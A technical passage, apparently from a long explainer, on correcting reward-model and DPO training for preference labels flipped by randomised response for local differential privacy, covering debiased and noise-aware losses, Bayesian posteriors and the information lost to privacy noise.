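s[s·ℓ(A) − (1 − s)·ℓ(B)] + (1 − s)[s·ℓ(B) − (1 − s)·ℓ(A)] = (2s − 1)·ℓ(A).

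The terms in ℓ(B) cancel, leaving the loss on her true label multiplied by a known constant. The constant doesn't affect which parameters are best. The gradients likewise average to 2s − 1 times the true gradient.

With ε = 1 and a model that scores A 2 points above B, ℓ(A) is 0.127 and ℓ(B) is 2.127. The debiased loss is −0.479 if the user reports A and 1.521 if the user reports B. If the user truly prefers A, these reports have probabilities 0.731 and 0.269, so the expected debiased loss is 0.059, which is 0.462 × 0.127. Neither debiased loss alone is close to the true loss of 0.127.

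The gradient that Chowdhury and colleagues derive also shows where the bias comes from. In terms of the push on the gap Δ between A and B, it amounts to

the ordinary push for the reported label + (1 − s)(2σ(Δ) − 1).

The second part doesn't depend on the label. If the model has already reached the correct gap of 1.39 for the 80% preference, naive training pushes the gap back down with an average strength of 0.16, because too many reports favour B. The second part pushes it up with equal strength, so the gap stays at 1.39.

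The same idea works when users pick their favourite from more than two answers. With four answers and ε = 1, the phone reports the true favourite with probability 0.48 and each of the others with probability 0.17. Chowdhury and colleagues correct the gradient by adding a term that is again the same for every reported label.

### Where the debiased loss came from

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) describes a 2013 result by Natarajan and colleagues on classifiers trained with wrong labels. If the flip rates are known, any loss on the noisy labels can be corrected so that it equals, on average, the loss on the clean labels. Natarajan's later paper with Chowdhury acknowledges the similarity, but it bounds how close the estimated weights are to the true ones, whereas the 2013 work bounded how well the classifier predicts. In 2024, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan applied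 the correction to DPO and called the result robust DPO.

El Mansouri and colleagues apply the correction to rewards that are themselves single bits, such as whether an answer to a maths problem is right. With equal flip rates and ε = 1, a reported 1 becomes 1.58 and a reported 0 becomes −0.58, which average to the true value. They also point out that group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, cancels any correction that only shifts and stretches the rewards, because it subtracts the average reward of a group of answers and divides by the spread. A developer who fed privatised thumbs-up bits straight into GRPO would therefore gain nothing from correcting them this way. The correction survives in a reward model's loss because that loss isn't a linear function of the reward.

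### How the two corrections treat a surprising label

Both corrections give the right answer for one pair with many labels, but they treat individual labels very differently. The table shows how strongly one report of A pushes the gap upwards at ε = 1. The debiased figures include a division by 2s − 1, which makes them match the push from the true label on average.

| Current gap in favour of A | Naive loss | Noise-aware loss | Debiased loss |
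|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.56 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 1.46 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

The noise-aware loss gives little weight to a label that contradicts a confident model. Wang and colleagues see this as its main strength, because wrong labels tend to end up among the badly misranked pairs. It is also a weakness if the model is confident and mistaken, since unflipped labels then do little to correct it. The largest gradient a label can produce at ε = 1 is only 0.24, so training may need a higher learning rate. Wang and colleagues offer a rescaled loss that brings the maximum back to 1.

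The debiased loss never stops pushing. In the logistic case ℓ(B) = ℓ(A) + Δ, and after division by 2s − 1 the debiased loss for a report of A simplifies to

ℓ(A) − Δ/(e^ε − 1).

The first part is the ordinary convex loss and the second is linear in Δ, so the sum is convex in Δ and also in the weights of a linear model. Chowdhury and colleagues could therefore prove a guarantee for every ε above zero. But the linear part has no lower bound, so the loss keeps falling as Δ grows. At ε = 1, the loss is about −5.8 when Δ is 10 and about −58 when Δ is 100.

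A linear model with few features can't easily fit the flipped labels, because it has to fit thousands of labels with the same weights, and the flips largely cancel. Chowdhury and colleagues also cap the length of the weight vector at B. A large neural network can treat each pair separately. With one label per pair, it can push its training loss towards zero by widening every reward gap in favour of the reported label, including the 27% of labels that are flips. The noise-aware loss leaves much less to gain from memorising, because at ε = 1 it is 0.69 for a gap of zero and can't fall below 0.31.

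Training for a single pass limits the damage. The debiased gradient is right on average only if the current parameters don't yet depend on whether that label was flipped. This is true the first time the developer uses the label, but by the second pass the parameters already depend on the flip, so the errors from flipped labels no longer cancel exactly. The efficient training algorithm that Chowdhury and colleagues analyse uses each label once.

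Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on language models. They flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in two datasets, Anthropic-HH (dialogue) and TL;DR (Reddit summaries). These are the flip rates of randomised response at ε ≈ 1.4 and ε ≈ 0.4 respectively. They generated 20 answers to each prompt with a fine-tuned model, used the reward model to choose the best, and had GPT-5 compare it with the fine-tuned model's default answer. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the chosen answer won with 40% of the labels flipped.

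| Language model and task | Naive | Debiased | Noise-aware (URM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 69.7 | 72.4 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 69.1 | 68.6 | 77.5 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 43.9 | 52.1 | 58.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 63.3 | 64.7 | 71.6 |

Across both models, both datasets and all three flip rates (including no added flips), the noise-aware loss beat the debiased one in 11 of 12 comparisons. Choosing the best of 20 answers uses only the reward model's ranking, so these results also show that naive training damages the ranking in practice. With Qwen on the dialogue task, naive training's win rate fell from 63.4% with no added flips to 43.9%, so the answer the reward model ranked highest was usually worse than the default answer.

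In a test on Llama-3.1-8B with another dataset, UltraFeedback, and no added flips, the debiased loss had a win rate of 63.6%, compared with 68.9% for the naive loss and 72.5% for the noise-aware loss. These results fit the worry about overfitting, although the experiments don't isolate the cause. The experiments also differ from the privacy setting, where the flip rate is published. Here the original labels already contained an unknown number of mistakes, so Wang and colleagues searched for good settings for each method.

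### Why overstating the flip rate is risky

Wang and colleagues also prove that assuming too much noise does no harm, as long as the assumed rate stays below one half. The proof assumes that people always choose the better answer, which makes the ideal reward gap infinite, so overstating the noise can't increase it. A developer who is unsure of the noise rate can't rely on this proof if people sometimes choose the worse answer.

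When people disagree, as they often do, the ideal gap under the Bradley–Terry model is finite. In the earlier example of an 80% preference at ε = 1, phones flip 27% of labels, so a fraction 0.639 of the reported labels favour the preferred answer. A developer who assumed a flip rate of 30% would infer a preference of (0.639 − 0.3)/0.4, or 85%, and a gap of 1.71 instead of 1.39. Assuming 40% would give (0.639 − 0.4)/0.2, which is more than 100%, so training would drive the gap towards infinity. The two answers would still be in the right order, but the scale that the correction was supposed to restore would be wrong. Using the exact published rate avoids this problem.

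### PrivDPO is randomised response with a correction

Jiang and colleagues' method, PrivDPO, adds noise during training instead of flipping labels. They argue that this avoids a bias that randomised response introduces into DPO. Their method is the debiased loss in another form.

They begin with the DPO gradient for one comparison, which is

−β·ψ·v.

The vector v is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The number ψ = σ(−Δ) is the probability that the current model gives to the choice the person didn't make. If the label were reversed, the gradient would be −β(ψ − 1)v. The texts alone determine the line along which v lies, so the private label affects only the coefficient, which is either ψ or ψ − 1. It is therefore enough to randomise that coefficient, without randomising the billions of other directions.

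PrivDPO replaces ψ with one of two values:

- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability s
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability 1 − s

At ε = 1, the two possible gradients are ψ + 0.58 and ψ − 1.58, and their average, weighted by probability, is ψ. Reversing the true label would leave the two gradients the same but swap their probabilities. Each gradient is therefore at most e^ε times as likely under one label as under the other, which is the privacy guarantee.

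Each example's gradient can take more than 100 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion parameters, so Jiang and colleagues avoid handling these gradients separately. They multiply each example's DPO loss by a random weight instead, which has the same effect and needs only a small change to the training code.

Now let the user's phone do the randomising. It flips the label with probability 1 − s, and the developer applies the debiased loss, divided by 2s − 1, to whatever arrives. Let Δ be the implicit reward gap in favour of the answer she really chose. The ordinary loss on her true label has slope −ψ in Δ, and the loss on the opposite label has slope 1 − ψ. If the phone sent the true label, the slope of the debiased loss is

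[−s·ψ − (1 − s)(1 − ψ)] ÷ (2s − 1) = −[ψ + (1 − s)/(2s − 1)] = −[ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1)].

If the phone flipped the label, the slope is

[s(1 − ψ) + (1 − s)ψ] ÷ (2s − 1) = −[ψ − s/(2s − 1)] = −[ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1)].

Multiplying each slope by βv gives the parameter gradient. The two possible gradients and their probabilities are the same as PrivDPO's, so in a single pass through the data, the two methods produce updates with exactly the same distribution.

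The recipe for a developer who never sees the true labels is even simpler than the original. For each comparison, treat the reported answer as the chosen one, calculate ψ accordingly, and multiply the DPO loss by

1 + 1/(ψ(e^ε − 1)),

holding the weight fixed while computing the gradient. The training step involves no further randomness, because the phone has already tossed the coin. Moving the coin to the phone extends PrivDPO's protection to cover the developer, and it costs no accuracy.

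The algebra shows that post-processing the flipped labels is enough to remove the bias from randomised response. Jiang and colleagues conclude otherwise, writing that this takes more than "a simple post-processing of the flipped preferences" and requires the special structure of the DPO loss. The bias they calculate is real, but it comes from applying the ordinary DPO loss to flipped labels without correction. They also test randomised response in this uncorrected form, so its shortfall against PrivDPO measures the value of the correction. They cite neither Chowdhury and colleagues' paper nor the 2013 work on noisy labels.

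*Improved Bounds* cites a general result that helps explain the match: any ε-private way of randomising a single bit on the user's side is equivalent to randomised response followed by further processing. PrivDPO randomises the influence of a single bit, so a version based on flipped labels must exist.

The two versions do differ if training continues for a second pass. PrivDPO adds fresh noise, which uses more of the privacy budget, but some of that noise averages out. With randomised response, the model sees the same flipped labels again and has another chance to memorise them.

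The debiased loss is also easier to use with other training methods. Jiang and colleagues note that their analysis depends on the exact form of the DPO loss and doesn't directly cover variants such as IPO and SimPO, which learn from pairs of answers but use different losses. The cancellation behind the debiased loss works for any loss ℓ that the developer can calculate for both possible labels, so it applies to these variants without a new privacy proof.

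## How does noise-aware Bayesian inference use the known flip rate?

Minimizing a corrected loss gives the developer one set of reward-model parameters, with no indication of how far off they might be. Knowing this matters more when phones have flipped a quarter of the labels. Bayesian inference gives a posterior distribution that shows how uncertain the parameters are, and it can account for the known flip rate by using the same likelihood as the noise-aware loss.

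### Summing over the label nobody sees

The noise-aware likelihood of a report has two terms, one for the case in which the phone kept the user's label and one for the case in which it flipped it. The posterior multiplies the prior by one such sum for every comparison i:

p(θ | all reports) ∝ p(θ) × ∏ᵢ [s·σ(Δᵢ) + (1 − s)·σ(−Δᵢ)].

Here Δᵢ is the reward gap in favour of the reported answer under a reward model with parameters θ. The sign ∝ means the right-hand side still needs rescaling.

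Each phone randomises its own label independently, so the developer can sum over the two possible true labels for each user separately. For 1,000 users, this takes 1,000 sums of two terms each, instead of one sum over all 2^1000 possible datasets of true labels.

A common prior is a normal distribution centred on zero for each weight, which makes very large weights improbable. With this prior, the most probable θ given the labels is the one that minimises the noise-aware loss plus a penalty on the squared weights, known as weight decay. Training with the noise-aware loss and weight decay therefore finds the peak of a posterior.

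The factors can have different values of s. If some users choose ε = 0.5 and others choose ε = 2, the factor for each label uses the keep probability of the phone that sent it. Labels from volunteers who don't mind sharing their true choices have s = 1.

### A thousand users and one pair of answers

Suppose 1,000 users compare the same two answers, 70% of them prefer A, and their phones randomise the labels at ε = 1. About 592 phones will report A. The developer wants to estimate the share of users who prefer A, and starts with a prior that makes every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. The 95% interval contains the middle 95% of the posterior.

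| What the developer does | Centre | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the true labels | 0.70 | 0.67–0.73 |
| Treats the reports as true labels | 0.59 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Uses the noise-aware likelihood | 0.70 | 0.63–0.77 |

The naive interval is about as narrow as the one from true labels, but it misses the true share by a wide margin. The noise-aware interval contains the true share and is more than twice as wide, because Warner's correction divides by 2s − 1, which is 0.46 here. The extra width reflects real uncertainty, since 592 reports of A are compatible with a true share anywhere from a modest majority to more than three quarters.

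On the reward scale, the true gap is 0.85. The noise-aware interval of 0.55 to 1.18 contains this value, while the naive interval of 0.25 to 0.50 does not. With 100,000 users, the naive interval for the share would shrink to 0.589–0.595 and the noise-aware one to 0.693–0.707.

### How likely is it that the phone flipped a given label?

The same two terms give the probability that a particular report is a flip. Dividing the second term by the sum of both, and using s/(1 − s) = e^ε, gives

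P(flipped | report, θ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(Δ + ε)).

| Model's gap in favour of the reported answer | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 97% | 95% | 88% | 50% |
| −2 | 82% | 73% | 50% | 12% |
| 0 | 38% | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 8% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |

A report is probably a flip when the model scores the other answer more than ε higher than the reported one. Since θ is uncertain, the developer averages the probability of a flip over the posterior of θ.

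A developer can be 95% sure that a phone flipped someone's label, and hence 95% sure of what she really chose. This is less alarming than it may seem, because with a gap of −4 the model already gave a 98% probability that she would pick B, based almost entirely on other people's labels. Her report of A lowered that to 95%, which moved the developer's guess away from her true choice.

In *Data Augmentation MCMC for Bayesian Inference from Privatized Data*, Ju, Awan and colleagues (2022) describe a method that fills in guesses for all the hidden data. They explain in the supplement that this breaks no privacy guarantee because the method only post-processes private outputs. They concede there that someone with accurate enough prior information could still infer a person's data correctly, and say that no existing privacy framework can prevent this.

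### From private databases to private labels

*Probabilistic Inference and Differential Privacy* (Williams and McSherry, 2010) introduced the idea of putting the privacy noise into the likelihood. Earlier researchers had mostly designed private outputs to be used directly. Williams and McSherry pointed out that differential privacy protects data through randomness, not by keeping the method secret. An analyst can therefore know the exact probability of each output given each possible dataset, and apply Bayes' rule.

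They tested this on logistic regression, which is the same model as a linear reward model. A trusted server released a series of noisy gradients, and they compared the last estimate from ordinary gradient ascent with a posterior that used all the gradients. On US census data with ε = 0.1, the posterior reduced the average error rate from 43% to 36%, compared with 26% for a model fitted to the raw data. On a diabetes dataset with only 691 records, the error rate rose slightly, from 44% to 46%. At ε = 1, the census gain was only about 2 percentage points. When they added a few records without privacy protection to a synthetic dataset, the error dropped sharply, which suggests that a small group of volunteers with s = 1 could be valuable to a developer.

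Karwa, Kifer and Slavković (2015), in *Private Posterior distributions from Variational approximations*, treated the original data as missing values and derived fast approximations to the resulting posterior. In simulations, these approximations did better than ignoring the noise.

Bernstein and Sheldon (2018), in *Differentially Private Bayesian Inference for Exponential Families*, tested whether noise-aware posteriors are calibrated, meaning that a 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time. They drew a parameter from the prior, simulated data and privacy noise, computed the posterior, and recorded where the true parameter fell within it. Over many repeats, the true parameter should fall in each tenth of a calibrated posterior equally often. Their posteriors passed this test in every setting they tried, with ε at 0.01 and 0.1. With 1,000 people and ε = 0.01, the naive posterior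 was usually "too tight at the wrong value", and the true parameter lay far out in one of its tails.

Bernstein and Sheldon assumed a trusted curator who adds noise once to a total. The naive posterior then eventually becomes correct, because a fixed amount of noise matters less as the total grows. Under randomised response, collecting more labels does not correct the naive posterior, because each new label has its own chance of being flipped.

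### Bayesian inference with local noise

Kulkarni, Jälkö and colleagues (2021), in *Locally Differentially Private Bayesian Inference*, extended the method to data that people randomise themselves. Their logistic regression experiment is the closest published experiment to the reward-model problem. They used the Adult dataset, about 48,000 census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They first compressed the features with principal component analysis and held back a fifth of the records for testing.

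One of the two Bayesian models is the perturbed-input model, in which each person adds Gaussian noise to their features and applies randomised response to the income label, using half the privacy budget for each. The analyst then has to sum over the true label and integrate over the true features. The integral has no exact solution, so the model uses a quadratic approximation to the logistic curve. To save time, it was fitted to a random sample of 10,000 records.

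In the sufficient-statistics model, each person multiplies their features by one another and by the label, adds Gaussian noise and sends the results. The analyst needs only the totals, so the model could use all the records. The model relies on an approximation from the group's earlier paper on the trusted-curator setting, *Differentially Private Bayesian Inference for Generalized Linear Models* (Kulkarni, Jälkö and colleagues, 2020).

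Kulkarni and colleagues compared their Bayesian models with LDP-SGD, which produces a point estimate. In LDP-SGD, each person sends one noisy gradient and the server updates the model group by group. The comparison used AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, averaged over 30 repeats. The sufficient-statistics model beat LDP-SGD for ε up to 0.8 and nearly matched it at larger values, with fewer rounds of messages. The perturbed-input model did worse. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that splitting the budget left so much noise on the features that it hid the correlations between them.

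So the model that used randomised response on the label did worse, but this is weak evidence against using it for preferences. Under label privacy the developer knows the features exactly, so the whole privacy budget goes to the label, and the likelihood needs neither an integral over features nor a quadratic approximation. A fair test would drop the feature noise, which Kulkarni and colleagues had no reason to do.

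They didn't report calibration for logistic regression either. They checked it on three simpler tasks, estimating a normal distribution, an exponential distribution and the shares of several categories. In the normal distribution test, they used 5,000 values and 500 repeats, and the intervals contained the true parameters about as often as they should, even at the strictest privacy setting.

The category task uses a form of randomised response. The usual point estimate, which is related to Warner's survey formula, can give negative shares or shares that don't add up to one. With true shares of 70%, 20% and 10% and ε = 0.5, the Bayesian estimate had 10–30% less error than a point estimate adjusted to prevent this. The advantage was largest in small samples.

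### Guessing the true labels and refitting

When the likelihood is too hard to sum, an analyst can guess the hidden data instead. Ju and colleagues alternate between drawing parameters as if the current guesses were the true data and redrawing each person's data given those parameters and the private output. After many rounds, the drawn parameters follow the exact noise-aware posterior. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that sample a distribution by moving through it at random, visiting each region in proportion to its probability.

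In the example with 1,000 users, suppose the current guess is that 70% prefer A. The developer keeps each of the 592 reports of A as A with probability 0.86, so about 511 stay. The developer changes each of the 408 reports of B to A with probability 0.46, which adds about 188. The guessed dataset then has roughly 700 As, and the developer draws a new guess for the share who prefer A from the ordinary posterior for 700 out of 1,000.

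The redrawing has to be random. If 80% of users preferred A, a reported B would more likely than not be a flip. A developer who replaced every label with its most likely true value would change all the Bs to As and conclude that everyone prefers A.

Ju and colleagues' method works for almost any private output whose probability the analyst can calculate. For each person, it proposes new data from the model and accepts the proposal with a probability that depends on the privacy noise. Ju and colleagues prove that this probability is at least e^(−ε), or 37% at ε = 1, and that each round takes time proportional to the number of people. Eng, Awan and colleagues (2024) implemented the method in *dapper*, a package for the statistical language R. Chang, Awan and Rao build on the method in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference on Privatized Data* with a sampler that uses gradients.

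This method is probably more complicated than the developer needs for preference labels. A high acceptance rate doesn't mean that the parameters move quickly. In the example, successive draws of the share have a correlation of about 0.81, because the developer generates much of the guessed dataset from the old share. Summing the two terms directly avoids the guessing. The method's one practical advantage is that its first step can use existing software for ordinary logistic regression unchanged.

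### Computing a posterior for a reward model

If the developer freezes the language model and trains only a linear layer on top, θ has perhaps a few thousand weights. The developer can calculate every answer's features once and store them. Each step of an MCMC sampler then takes about as much computation as a pass of logistic regression, and only the likelihood formula changes. Kulkarni and colleagues used a standard MCMC sampler in off-the-shelf software. They ran four chains from separate starts and checked that the chains agreed.

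A full neural network has too many parameters for exact Bayesian inference, so researchers approximate it. The Laplace approximation trains the model as usual and then fits a normal distribution centred on the trained parameters. The curvature of the loss at that point sets the distribution's spread, which is narrower in directions where the loss rises steeply because the data constrain the parameters more tightly there. Calculating the curvature requires the Hessian, a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of parameters.

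Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, therefore apply it only to the last layer, which has about 512 parameters in their model. They use the uncertainty to choose which answers to compare next. With 1,400 labels, their reward model reached 59.7% accuracy at its best setting, against 56.1% for ordinary RLHF. With 3,500 labels, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, though these come from a single run. The labels came from another reward model instead of human annotators and had no privacy noise. In the 3,500-label test, the best setting gave no weight to the term that favours uncertain comparisons, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from measuring uncertainty well.

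*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) likewise treats the final-layer weights as random. But a last-layer posterior assumes the features are right, so its intervals will be too narrow if flipped labels have distorted the layers underneath. A posterior over low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen model, covers more of the network. According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), a Laplace approximation over these adapters improves the calibration of fine-tuned language models, and other researchers have used it for reward models.

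An even simpler method is to train an ensemble of reward models from different random starts and treat their disagreement as the uncertainty. Each model should use the noise-aware loss, because naive models would all produce nearly the same shrunken reward gaps.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared several of these approximations on simulated robot tasks. The paper's own method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a normal distribution over only 200 directions in parameter space and updates it after each label, without revisiting earlier ones. With 60 labels per task, it predicted held-out preferences as well as or better than ensembles, dropout, a Laplace approximation and last-layer MCMC. It ran about 5 times as fast as the ensemble and more than 40 times as fast as the MCMC. On one walking task, its predicted probabilities matched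 the observed frequencies most closely, although the ensemble had a slightly better Brier score, which also rewards sharper predictions.

To use PreferenceEKF on privatised labels, a developer would replace the Bradley–Terry probability in each update with the noise-aware one. But Zhou and Biyik used reward models with only two layers of 64 units, and they say it is unclear whether the approach will work for those built on large language models. Their simulated labels also came from a single set of preferences. When they tried labels from a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted well.

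Alrawajfeh, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Noise-Aware Differentially Private Variational Inference*, handle larger models by using gradient steps to fit a simple distribution to the posterior. They obtain well-calibrated predictions for logistic regression on the Adult data.

### When the posterior has two peaks

The posterior of a linear reward model under a normal prior has a single peak with true labels, but it can have several with privatised labels because the noise-aware loss isn't convex.

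Suppose a reward model has only one weight θ, the value people place on an extra 100 words. The prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and ε = 1. In ten comparisons, one answer is 100 words longer, and eight phones report that their users prefer the longer answer. In ten others, one answer is 1,000 words longer, but only four phones report that their users prefer the longer answer.

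A developer who took these reports at face value would conclude that people hardly care about length. Given the known flip rate, it is also possible that people like long answers so much that they nearly always choose them, and that all six reports against the very long answers are flips. The posterior therefore has a narrow peak at about −0.06 and a lower, much broader one at about 2.1. Around two thirds of the probability is in the broad peak.

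A Laplace approximation at the higher peak would put θ between about −0.4 and 0.3 and miss most of the posterior. PreferenceEKF would have the same problem because it also keeps only one normal distribution. With a hundred times as many reports in the same proportions, the second peak would almost disappear. A real dataset is large, but it may still have few comparisons that provide information about a particular feature.

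The Laplace approximation can also fail more visibly, by giving a negative variance. A report adds negative curvature when the model scores the reported answer more than ε/2 below the other, and at ε = 1 that includes many ordinary reports. The total curvature can't be negative in any direction at a true peak, but training on a large network usually stops before reaching one. The negative terms can then outweigh the positive ones in some direction, and the approximation would give a negative variance there. Cercola and colleagues list this as a known problem with neural networks even without privacy noise. Small ε makes it worse because the positive terms shrink too, leaving less to offset the negative ones.

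The usual repair is to replace each report's curvature with its average over the two reports the phone could have sent:

(2s − 1)²·σ′(Δ)² ÷ [p̃(1 − p̃)],

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function and p̃ is the model's predicted share of reports for A. This is never negative. A normal prior helps as well, by adding the same positive amount in every direction. Neither measure reveals a second peak, however. For that, the developer has to start several chains or ensemble members from different places. One sensible start is the minimum of the debiased loss, which is bowl-shaped for a linear model.

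### When does the posterior differ from a point estimate?

Chowdhury and colleagues estimate a single θ, and with enough data a Bayesian developer would get nearly the same estimate. In the example with 1,000 users, the maximum likelihood estimate and the centre of the posterior are both 0.70. The prior has almost no influence, and the posterior adds only the interval.

Now suppose there are only ten users, and nine of their phones report A at ε = 1. Even if everyone preferred A, only 73% of phones would report it on average. The observed 90% is higher, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is that 100% of users prefer A and the reward gap is infinite. Under the flat prior, the posterior mean is 83%, the 95% interval runs from 46% to over 99%, and there is a 4% chance that most users prefer B. The single estimate of 100% is a poor summary of these reports because it leaves out this uncertainty.

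Most real preference data look more like the second case, with one or two labels for each pair. The shared parameters pool information across pairs, so a feature that appears in thousands of comparisons gets a narrow posterior, while a rare one gets a posterior close to the prior. The posterior for a topic that only a few users ask about will therefore tend to stay close to the prior.

The developer should then expect the prior to affect the results, sometimes for the worse. Ju and colleagues repeatedly simulated 100 records from a linear regression with fixed coefficients and computed 90% intervals under a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2. At ε = 0.1, the intervals for a coefficient of −2.89 contained it only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for two coefficients nearer zero. At ε = 10, all three figures were between 85% and 93%. Ju and colleagues suggest that the prior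 was responsible, or that limiting the data to a fixed range before adding noise lost information that the method couldn't recover. Bernstein and Sheldon define calibration as an average over parameters drawn from the prior, so intervals can be calibrated overall but still fail for unusual values, as long as they do better elsewhere. For a reward model, the unusual values would be very strong preferences.

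### Why the debiased loss doesn't give a posterior

Exponentiating the negative of the debiased loss and multiplying by a prior gives a distribution with the right centre but the wrong width. The same steps give a posterior when applied to the ordinary loss, because that loss is the negative logarithm of a likelihood.

In the example with 1,000 users, the debiased loss (after division by 2s − 1) sums to the loss that 699 true votes for A and 301 for B would give. Exponentiating it therefore gives the interval for 1,000 true labels, 0.67–0.73. The correction removes the bias, but the interval leaves out the uncertainty added by the random flips. If the developer repeated the survey many times, these 95% intervals would contain the true share only about 60% of the time. Without the division by 2s − 1, the interval widens to 0.66–0.74, but such intervals would still contain the true share only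 79% of the time.

Scaling the loss down further can't fix this in general, because the right factor depends on the pair. It is about 0.19 when 70% of users prefer A but 0.05 when 95% do, and a reward model has to learn from both kinds of pair at once. The method fails for the ten users, whose corrected counts are 13.7 votes for A and −3.7 for B. With these counts and a flat prior on the share, the exponentiated loss has an infinite total, so it can't be normalised into a probability distribution.

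A noise-corrected loss that is right on average is enough to find the best parameters, but the spread of a posterior depends on the probability of the labels actually reported.

### Has anyone tested this on privatised preferences?

No published experiment appears to have fitted a noise-aware posterior to preference labels that users' devices had randomised. Chowdhury and colleagues use randomised preference labels but compute only point estimates. Kulkarni and colleagues compute a posterior, but for census data with noisy features, and recent work on Bayesian reward models uses labels without privacy noise. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that locally private alignment methods have mainly used randomised response on pairs, and proposes a different randomiser for ranked lists of answers. A noise-aware posterior could also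 account for this randomiser, given the published probability of each output.

A developer could run much of the missing test without any true labels. Following Bernstein and Sheldon, the developer would draw θ from the prior, simulate choices between the real answer pairs, flip them at the published rate and check how often the 95% intervals contain θ. The simulated flips would follow the same distribution as the real ones, which is rarely possible for other kinds of label noise. The test would reveal a bad Laplace approximation or a missed peak, but not whether the prior is sensible or whether people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

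This requires real reports that the model hasn't trained on, which can be privatised. If the model predicts a 70% preference for A across a group of comparisons at ε = 1, then 59% of the reports in that group should favour A. With 1,000 reports, the observed share would typically be within 3 percentage points of 59%, which is enough to detect an error of about 7 points in the predicted preference.

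## How much information is lost for good, and how many more comparisons replace it?

In the example with 1,000 users at ε = 1, the noise-aware interval for the share who prefer A ran from 0.63 to 0.77, while true labels gave 0.67 to 0.73. A better analysis of the same reports would not close that gap. Anyone who has the true labels can flip them at the published rate and then run any method designed for privatised labels, so true labels are always at least as useful. Nobody can turn the reports back into true labels, because the phone doesn't send the results of its coin tosses. More reports would narrow the interval, and the developer can calculate how many more are needed.

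### What survives a flip

The calculation uses Fisher information, which measures how much the probabilities of the data change when an unknown quantity changes slightly. Here the unknown is the reward gap between A and B. Each label has a score, which is the slope of the logarithm of its probability as the gap increases. If a share p of users prefer A, a label of A has score 1 − p and a label of B has score −p. The Fisher information of one label is the average squared score:

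p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The information in independent labels adds up, so n labels contain n times as much as one. By the Cramér–Rao bound, an estimate that is right on average has a variance of at least 1 ÷ (total information).

If the phone may have flipped the label, the developer can work out only the expected score given the report. Barnes, Chen and Özgür (2020), in *Fisher information under local differential privacy*, use the fact that the information left in a private report is the average square of this expected score. Take p = 0.7 and ε = 1. A true A has score 0.30 and a true B has score −0.70. Only 86% of reported As come from people who picked A, so a reported A has an expected score of 0.16. A reported B has an expected score of −0.24. The average square falls from 0.21 to 0.039, so 19% of the information survives.

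The general formula for the surviving fraction is

(2s − 1)² · p(1 − p) ÷ [p̃(1 − p̃)],

where p̃ is again the share of phones that report A. When p changes slightly, p̃ changes by only 2s − 1 times as much, and information depends on the square of that change. The rest of the formula compares the variance of a true label with the variance of a report.

The reciprocal of the fraction is the number of privatised comparisons needed to replace one clean comparison. For p = 0.7, this number is about 20 at ε = 0.5, 5.4 at ε = 1, 1.9 at ε = 2 and 1.1 at ε = 4. So at ε = 1 the developer would need about 5,400 users to match 1,000 true labels. When ε is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

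A different randomiser wouldn't help, since any ε-private way of randomising one bit is equivalent to randomised response plus further processing, which can't add information. Barnes and colleagues prove that, for any kind of data, a private report keeps at most the smaller of (e^ε − 1)² and e^ε times the original information. This limit is loose for preference labels. At ε = 0.5 it is 42%, while the true figure for p = 0.7 is 5%, and at ε = 1 it exceeds 100%.

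The Cramér–Rao bound covers only estimates that are right on average, and Bayesian estimates usually aren't, because the prior pulls them towards its centre. Barnes and colleagues therefore use a second result, the van Trees inequality, which holds for every estimator. For a single reward gap, it puts the squared error, averaged over the prior, at no less than

1 ÷ (average information in the reports + information in the prior).

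A prior helps, but by a fixed amount. A normal prior on the gap with standard deviation 3 adds 1/9 to the information, about as much as three privatised labels at p = 0.7 and ε = 1. The bound also applies only to the average error across possible gaps, because a developer who ignored the data and always guessed a gap of 0.85 would be exactly right in this example and wrong for nearly every other gap.

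### Clear-cut comparisons lose the most

The table gives the number of privatised comparisons that replace one clean comparison.

| Share who prefer A | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 70% | 20 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 25 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 45 | 11 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 83 | 20 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 98% | 201 | 48 | 10 | 2.0 |

The multiplier is so large for the clear-cut pairs because clean labels are so good there. Xu, Sun and Cheng (2024), in *Rate-Optimal Rank Aggregation with Private Pairwise Rankings*, calculate the variance of a privatised label after Warner's correction. Rearranged, their formula is

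p(1 − p) + e^ε/(e^ε − 1)².

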